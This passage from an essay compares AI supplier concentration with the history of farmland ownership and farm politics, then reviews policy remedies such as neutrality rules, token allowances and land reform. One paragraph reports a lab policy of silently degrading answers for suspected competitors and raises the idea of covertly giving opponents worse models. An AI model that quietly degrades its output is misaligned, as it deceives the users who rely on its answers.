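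But the lab was already making $12 on each of those users by selling the tokens. Undercutting its customer would cost it $5 a user each month, so it would need another reason to do it. A likely one is to keep users from leaving later. Cursor users can change models in a moment, while a lab's own tool keeps them on the lab's models, and a lab might accept a smaller profit now for that.

Ramzanali and Wheeler want a law barring model providers from unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality, much as earlier laws required railways and telephone companies to serve everyone. They would also stop providers from using customers' data to copy the customers' products. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a Vanderbilt report, recommends a similar rule, modelled on net neutrality for broadband. Farming has a small precedent in a 2026 Nebraska law that requires companies to get a farmer's separate written consent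 before selling the farmer's data. Farm Action describes it as the first state law to protect farmers' ownership of their data.

A neutrality rule would be hard to combine with restricted releases. A lab that kept a model from a competitor could claim that the competitor's security was inadequate, and a regulator would have to judge whether that was true. An exception for security work alone would be easier to police than one for any model a lab considers dangerous. The European Commission recently decided not to extend its main law on digital gatekeepers to generative AI services.

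### How easily customers can leave

These practices threaten customers much less if they can easily switch suppliers. AI users are better off than Deere owners in this respect, because a firm that pays by the token can send its next request to another lab. It still has to rewrite its instructions and test the results, which takes about as much work for a small firm as for a large one.

If switching AI suppliers costs $10,000, a firm that runs a million tasks a year would recover that within a year by switching when its supplier raised the price by more than 1 cent a task. A firm with 50,000 tasks would put up with a rise of up to 20 cents. Small customers are therefore easier to exploit, unless they buy through a software company that tests the alternatives once for all of them.

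Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* offers evidence that customers are stuck. Closed models have about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, although open-weight models are often cheaper and nearly as good. Those shares imply that customers pay about six times as much per unit of use for closed models. Brookings blames the ways closed providers lock in developers, but many customers may simply find that a better model saves them more in checking and corrections than it adds in price. The figures also don't show how often customers switch between closed labs, and Anthropic's rise past OpenAI in revenue during 2026 suggests that a good deal of spending does move.

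Customers who lost access to Fable 5 in June still had Anthropic's older models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A firm that depends heavily on AI can prepare for such a loss by keeping a second supplier tested and ready. At $10,000 a year, that would be cheap for a company like Uber but not for a firm of ten people.

A second supplier doesn't help if a chip shortage makes every lab ration access, or if a government applies the same order to all of them. Customers can be sure of keeping a model only if they have already downloaded its weights, which is the closest AI equivalent to owning a Fordson tractor. For demanding work, such a model would be about six to eight months behind the best.

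## From economic weight to political power

The forecast ends with the economically powerful gaining control of government. Landowners have done this in several countries, and economists have tried to measure how.

### Landlords who controlled votes

Until 1958 each Chilean party printed its own ballots. A voter had to ask for the ballot of the party he wanted, so others could easily find out how he voted. Large estates employed *inquilinos*, permanent resident workers, and on election day the owners accompanied them all to the polls.

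*Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2006) explains why parties got these votes through landlords instead of paying the workers. A landlord can't watch his workers all day, so he pays them more than they could earn elsewhere, which gives them something to lose if he catches them shirking. Suppose a place on the estate is worth $100 a month and the next best job $80. A worker who votes against the landlord's wishes risks losing $20 a month for years. The landlord already pays that $20 to get good work, so the vote costs him little extra. An independent smallholder has no job on an estate to lose, so a party would have to pay him the full price of his vote.

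Baland and Robinson tested this on 246 municipalities by comparing the 1957 election with the 1965 election, held after a single official ballot had made voting secret. In 1957, right-wing parties' share of the vote was about 6 points higher in municipalities where the inquilinos' share of voters was 14 percentage points higher. By 1965 this difference had vanished. The right lost 30 points in municipalities with more inquilinos than the median and 16 points in the others. In Colchagua province, the right's share fell from 70.2% to 22.5%.

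Some of that fall had other causes, since the Christian Democrats were winning over rural voters in the same years. The results are also weaker when comparing municipalities within the same province. But the share of land in large farms no longer predicted the vote once Baland and Robinson took the number of inquilinos into account. Land gave landlords power mainly because it came with people who depended on them. Bengtsson (2024) describes a follow-up study in which the two economists tracked weekly land prices from 1956 to 1960. After the reform, prices fell most where inquilinos were most common, so buyers had probably been paying for votes as well as land.

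This route to power doesn't suit AI. Ballots are now secret in most democracies, and a company that replaces its staff with AI has fewer people depending on it for work. Baland and Robinson point out that employers can still punish political activity they can see, such as union work or joining a demonstration.

### Large farms and school spending

Landowners could also use their influence to keep rural workers from leaving. *Inequality in Landownership, the Emergence of Human-Capital Promoting Institutions, and the Great Divergence* (Galor, Moav and Vollrath, 2009) presents a theory in which schooling makes people more productive in factories but hardly more productive on farms. Educated workers leave for the factories, which raises farm wages and lowers the return to land. Landowners therefore oppose school taxes, while factory owners support them. A landowner with enough money invested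 in industry would support them too.

Galor and colleagues compared American states between 1880 and 1940. For each state, they counted the largest farms that together held 20% of the farmland in 1880, then measured the share held by the same number of largest farms in later years. In Wisconsin, the share held by the largest 15,145 farms fell from 20% in 1880 to 12% by 1920. Across the states, a 10-percentage-point fall in this share was associated with 21 to 27% more school spending per child about twenty years later. By this estimate, Vermont, which spent $41 per child to California's $68, would have closed more than a third of that gap if its large farms had held as small a share of the land as California's did.

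The fall in the price of cotton relative to corn helps test whether farm size was the cause, because it reduced the advantage of large farms mainly in states with the right climate for cotton. This test gave a somewhat larger effect. However, the census counted a sharecropper's plot as a farm, so a plantation divided among thirty families looked like thirty small farms even if one person owned it all. The measure of farm size is therefore least reliable in the South, the region that matters most to the cotton test.

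Later evidence is mixed. Vollrath (2013), in *Inequality and school funding in the rural United States, 1890*, studied 1,345 rural counties and found that those with more unequal farms raised less in school taxes. The pattern was clear in the North but did not hold everywhere. An earlier version, *Inequality and school funding in the United States, 1890*, found that greater inequality went with higher school taxes among the most unequal counties. Ramcharan (2006), in *Inequality and Redistribution*, used rainfall and other natural conditions to isolate the effect of land inequality, and found less redistribution where land was more unequal. Large landowners probably held back public spending in many places, but not as a general rule.

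### Two towns in California

In the early 1940s the US Department of Agriculture employed an anthropologist, Walter Goldschmidt, to study what a law limiting farm acreage might do for rural towns. He compared Arvin, where large farms with absentee owners were common, with Dinuba, where most farms were family-run. Arvin had more poverty, a smaller middle class and fewer civic organisations, and its residents had less say in public decisions. According to CounterPunch's *The Future of Nebraska's Family Farms* (2006), Dinuba had a high school, four elementary schools and three public parks, while Arvin had one elementary school and a playground. The department at first suppressed his report, and opponents in California burned it in public.

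Hayes and Olmstead (1984), in *Farm Size and Community Quality*, objected that the two towns also differed in their economies, populations and geography. They thought Goldschmidt might still be right about large farms, but that his comparison gave that claim little support. Researchers who returned in 1977 found that the gap between the towns remained, but the other differences could have lasted just as long.

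Lobao and Stofferahn (2007) reviewed 51 studies of the question in *The community effects of industrialized farming*. Of these, 29 found mostly harmful effects, 13 found some harm and 9 found none. The results varied with the method. Five of the seven case studies found mostly harm, compared with 12 of the 27 statistical comparisons of many counties or states. The statistical studies can better account for other differences between places, but those that found no harm looked mainly at incomes and poverty, which leaves out much of what Goldschmidt saw in Arvin.

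A simple count also weights weak and strong studies equally. Both reviewers had testified as experts in lawsuits over state limits on corporate farming. The evidence on political power is even thinner. The review lists only four studies that found less democratic local decision-making, and one of them is Goldschmidt's.

### Why farmers kept their influence

American farmers kept much of their political power even as agriculture shrank from 26% of the workforce to under 2%. The federal government began supporting crop prices in the 1930s and still pays farmers today. In 2020, an exceptional year because of the pandemic and a trade dispute, direct payments reached about $46 billion, or roughly $23,000 per farm but only about $140 per American.

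The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why such small groups often win. A farmer with $23,000 at stake has good reason to pay dues to a lobby and call his congressman, while a taxpayer with $140 at stake does not. The American Farm Bureau Federation, founded in 1919, gave farmers a national organisation. Thinly populated farm states have as many senators as California. Since the 1970s, Congress has usually passed farm subsidies and food aid for the poor in the same bill, which gives city representatives a reason to vote for both.

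Sharecroppers had little of this influence, though they far outnumbered their landlords. Many lost their places in the 1930s, when the government paid landowners to grow less cotton. Few had money, and southern states kept most black sharecroppers from voting. The Southern Tenant Farmers' Union, which they founded in 1934, never had nearly as much influence as the Farm Bureau.

This history suggests that a handful of AI companies with a lot at stake could be very effective lobbyists. It also shows that people in a declining occupation can protect themselves for decades if they have votes, an organisation and something to bargain with.

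### Carvalho's argument

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) gives one of the most detailed accounts of how AI could bring about this kind of power. The worst case he describes, which he thinks governments should guard against, rests on five premises.

1. The best AI remains expensive to build and depends on knowledge that its makers keep to themselves.
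2. Governments exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, finance them and protect them, because they fear falling behind China and need economic growth to pay for pensions and health care.
3. The protected companies buy up other firms or take their profits.
4. Their wealth buys influence, and governments come to depend on them.
5. AI and robots replace workers, so the people at the top no longer have a reason to support public schools, welfare or democracy.

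Carvalho himself doubted the premise about cost. DeepSeek released its cheap R1 model just before he finished, and he accepted that small organisations might run powerful AI on their own computers. Open-weight models have since stayed within about six to eight months of the best models on demanding work. But he argued that profits could still concentrate in the companies that sell applications, just as Google and Amazon gained more from the internet than the firms that built its equipment.

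As evidence of government favour, Carvalho notes that President Trump revoked the previous administration's AI safety order on his first day back in office and announced the Stargate data-centre venture at the White House the next day. But in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models. The government was clearly the stronger party, which makes a takeover by the companies less likely. It does not reduce the other risk Carvalho fears, that an authoritarian state might take control of the companies' power.

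The premise that AI companies will absorb other firms depends on a business dismissing its staff, rebuilding its work around AI, and then being trapped when the supplier raises the price. Carvalho admits that this works best if the leading labs act together. So far they have been cutting prices, though if the price war ended, a few sellers could coordinate more easily than many.

### Political money and dependent governments

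AI companies and their investors have begun to spend heavily on American elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta committed tens of millions of dollars to its own funds. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safety rules. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025. These figures predate the last months of the 2026 midterm campaign, so the final totals were probably higher.

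The sums are small next to the roughly $16 billion spent on the 2024 federal elections, but a few million dollars can matter a great deal in a low-turnout primary. They are also small for the donors. Anthropic's $20 million is about 0.2% of what it spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. Carvalho expects a narrow elite with shared interests, but the leading companies still disagree about regulation and are funding opposite sides, which weakens his account for now.

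Carvalho also expects governments to come to depend on AI companies for revenue. If workers lose their jobs, income tax revenue falls just as more people need support, and governments have to bargain with the companies that have the money. This is more worrying for small countries than for the United States, because a company can sell to customers in Portugal while shifting its profits to a tax haven. He imagines rich families avoiding tax altogether by converting a car factory to make robots for their own household, leaving no sales to tax. A government could still tax the factory and the land under it, as American counties already tax farms.

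Control over access to AI models is another form of leverage. Carvalho suggests that suppliers could punish an opponent by quietly giving it a worse model, which would be hard to prove. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes a similar commercial case, in which Anthropic adopted a policy that could silently degrade some answers when a user seemed to be training a competing AI system, then dropped it after researchers objected. Nobody has shown that a lab has done this for political reasons, but a ministry that runs its benefits system on one company's model would have good reason to test another company's model.

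### If governments and employers need fewer workers

Carvalho's argument about labour doesn't require AI companies to have special market power. He relies on Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's argument that European elites extended the vote and built welfare states because they feared revolution. Strikes and riots threatened production, and production needed workers. If AI does the work, that threat weakens. Carvalho adds that surveillance makes protest harder, and cites studies which found that Chinese local governments bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and that the systems reduced further unrest.

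The evidence on schools gives his argument some support. Galor and colleagues theorize that factory owners backed public schools because they needed educated workers. Employers who no longer needed educated workers would have less reason to pay for schools.

Chile is evidence against Carvalho. Landlords there needed their inquilinos every day, but the inquilinos gained political freedom from a change in voting rules, not from being needed. Retired people are also a problem for his argument. They produce little, yet he says himself that politicians can't dismantle the pension systems. Retired people can vote, as could the American farmers who kept their subsidies after most of the country no longer needed to farm.

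But these groups have other advantages. Retired people have children who work and expect pensions of their own, and most farmers own land. A large population with neither jobs nor property would be weaker, perhaps closer to the sharecroppers. Elections would still protect it as long as the people in power respected the results, so Carvalho's scenario is most plausible in countries where elections are already weak. The scenario also depends on AI replacing most human work, and in 2026 nine in ten executives in a large survey reported that AI had not affected employment at their firms.

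### Policies for cost and access

Governments tried to help small farmers at several points in the chain, and most of the proposals for AI have a farm counterpart. Public credit addressed the first two links, the cost of the tool and the lead large users gain by buying first. The United States set up federal land banks in 1916 and expanded farm lending during the New Deal. Economists dispute how much this lending helped spread tractors. Loans that require land as security mostly help people who already own land, as the tractor loans did in Pakistan.

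*To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (Frazier, 2026) proposes avoiding this problem by giving every American a monthly allowance of tokens. The Treasury would buy the tokens in bulk, and people could spend them with any certified provider. Frazier prefers this to the "Universal Basic Compute" suggested by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, because a share of one company's model would leave everyone dependent on that company. The allowance would address the first link and the third, which is that small users cannot share the tool.

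He suggests the Universal Service Fund as one source of money. It subsidises telephone and broadband service and spends roughly $8 billion a year. Divided among about 270 million adults, the entire fund would provide about $2.50 each a month. At November 2026 prices, that buys 5 million output tokens on OpenAI's cheap Luna model but only about 62,000 on GPT-6.2 Astra. The allowance would cover many everyday questions but very little frontier work, unless Congress also adopted his other idea, a charge on the largest model providers.

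Evidence that a token floor would work is indirect. Frazier notes that having a lawyer lowers a person's chance of deportation by 35 percentage points, and that in one study law professors preferred AI answers to their colleagues' answers 75% of the time. Neither result shows that a chatbot would win a tenant's case, but they make legal help a sensible place to test a token floor. Federal loans closed the rural electricity gap, and much of the money went to customer-owned cooperatives. That precedent is encouraging, but electric lights take less practice to use than a frontier model. Wheeler (2026), in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, likewise warns that lower prices won't close the divide on their own.

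### Policies for the power of suppliers

Farmers also bought from a few large suppliers and sold to a few large buyers. The Capper-Volstead Act of 1922 allowed them to sell their crops jointly without breaking competition law, which acted on the fourth link by giving them more bargaining power over prices. Cooperatives could not stop prices from falling when every farm produced more, because they could not control how much outsiders grew. Small firms could buy AI jointly in the same way. If testing a second supplier costs $10,000 a year, twenty firms with similar work could share the test for $500 each.

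Competition law has worked better against particular abuses than against concentration itself. The Packers and Stockyards Act of 1921 gave the government power over meatpackers, yet the four largest beef packers' share of the market rose from about 36% in 1980 to about 85%. The repair case against Deere, by contrast, produced a specific promise to share software, and farmers can check whether the company keeps it.

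Carvalho wants competition authorities to return to the purpose of the Sherman Act of 1890, whose author feared "an autocrat of trade", and to limit control of the economy as well as prices. He suggests measuring chains of ownership. Someone who owns 51% of a company that owns 51% of ten others, each of which owns 51% of ten more, controls 111 companies but is entitled to only about 13% of the profits of those at the bottom. An index of market shares in each industry could miss most of that control. Such a measure would act on supplier power and on the last link, but no authority has yet shown that it could apply one without blocking useful mergers.

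Public computing would give people an alternative to the labs. Konwinski proposes a research commons funded with public and philanthropic money, with computing on the scale frontier work requires, though he concedes that it wouldn't match the largest labs' budgets. He points to the internet, which grew from publicly available standards. But a standard costs little to keep open, while a frontier model costs over a billion dollars to train and falls behind within months.

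A public university developed the tomato harvester, but large growers gained most from it, so public development does not guarantee that gains are widely shared. Carvalho proposes that each democracy build its own AI, and he lists projects in Denmark, India and Japan. All three use Nvidia's hardware, so they reduce dependence on American labs more than on American chips.

### Policies for ownership and political power

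Land reform acted directly on the fifth link, the takeover of the scarce asset. South Korea's 1950 reform banned tenancy and limited how much land a person could own. Galor and colleagues report that the number of households farming only their own land rose from 349,000 to 1.8 million in a year. Education's share of the government budget rose from 8% in 1948 to 15% in 1960. Taiwan also spent much more on schools after its reform. This fits the theory that landlords had held back spending on schools, but South Korea had also just left Japanese rule, and it passed its education law the year before the reform.

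Nine American states restrict corporations from farming or buying farmland, but Lobao and Stofferahn concede that such laws can't halt the shift to larger farms. Family farms did most of the expanding, so the laws targeted the wrong owners. A federal appeals court struck down South Dakota's version in 2003.

The closest AI proposal to land reform would spread ownership without breaking up companies. In 2021 Altman suggested that large companies pay 2.5% of their market value in shares each year to a fund for all citizens, alongside a 2.5% tax on private land. If people kept their shares, the public would own about a fifth of each company after ten years. Alaska has run a smaller version since 1982, paying residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. Politicians now decide the size of the dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. Some of the income from American farmland was also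 spread more widely, without any policy, because growing farms pay rent to landlords who do not farm.

Chile's ballot reform is the best evidence that a rule can separate wealth from votes. It was cheap, and it worked within two elections. Separating money from politics is harder in the US today, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that companies may spend without limit on independent campaigning. Carvalho proposes sortition, or choosing some legislators at random, as ancient Athens chose its councils. France, Ireland and Canada have used randomly chosen assemblies to discuss particular questions. Legislators chosen this way would owe nothing to donors but would know less than the lobbyists, and nobody has tested whether a chamber that included them could resist pressure from companies with billions of dollars at stake.
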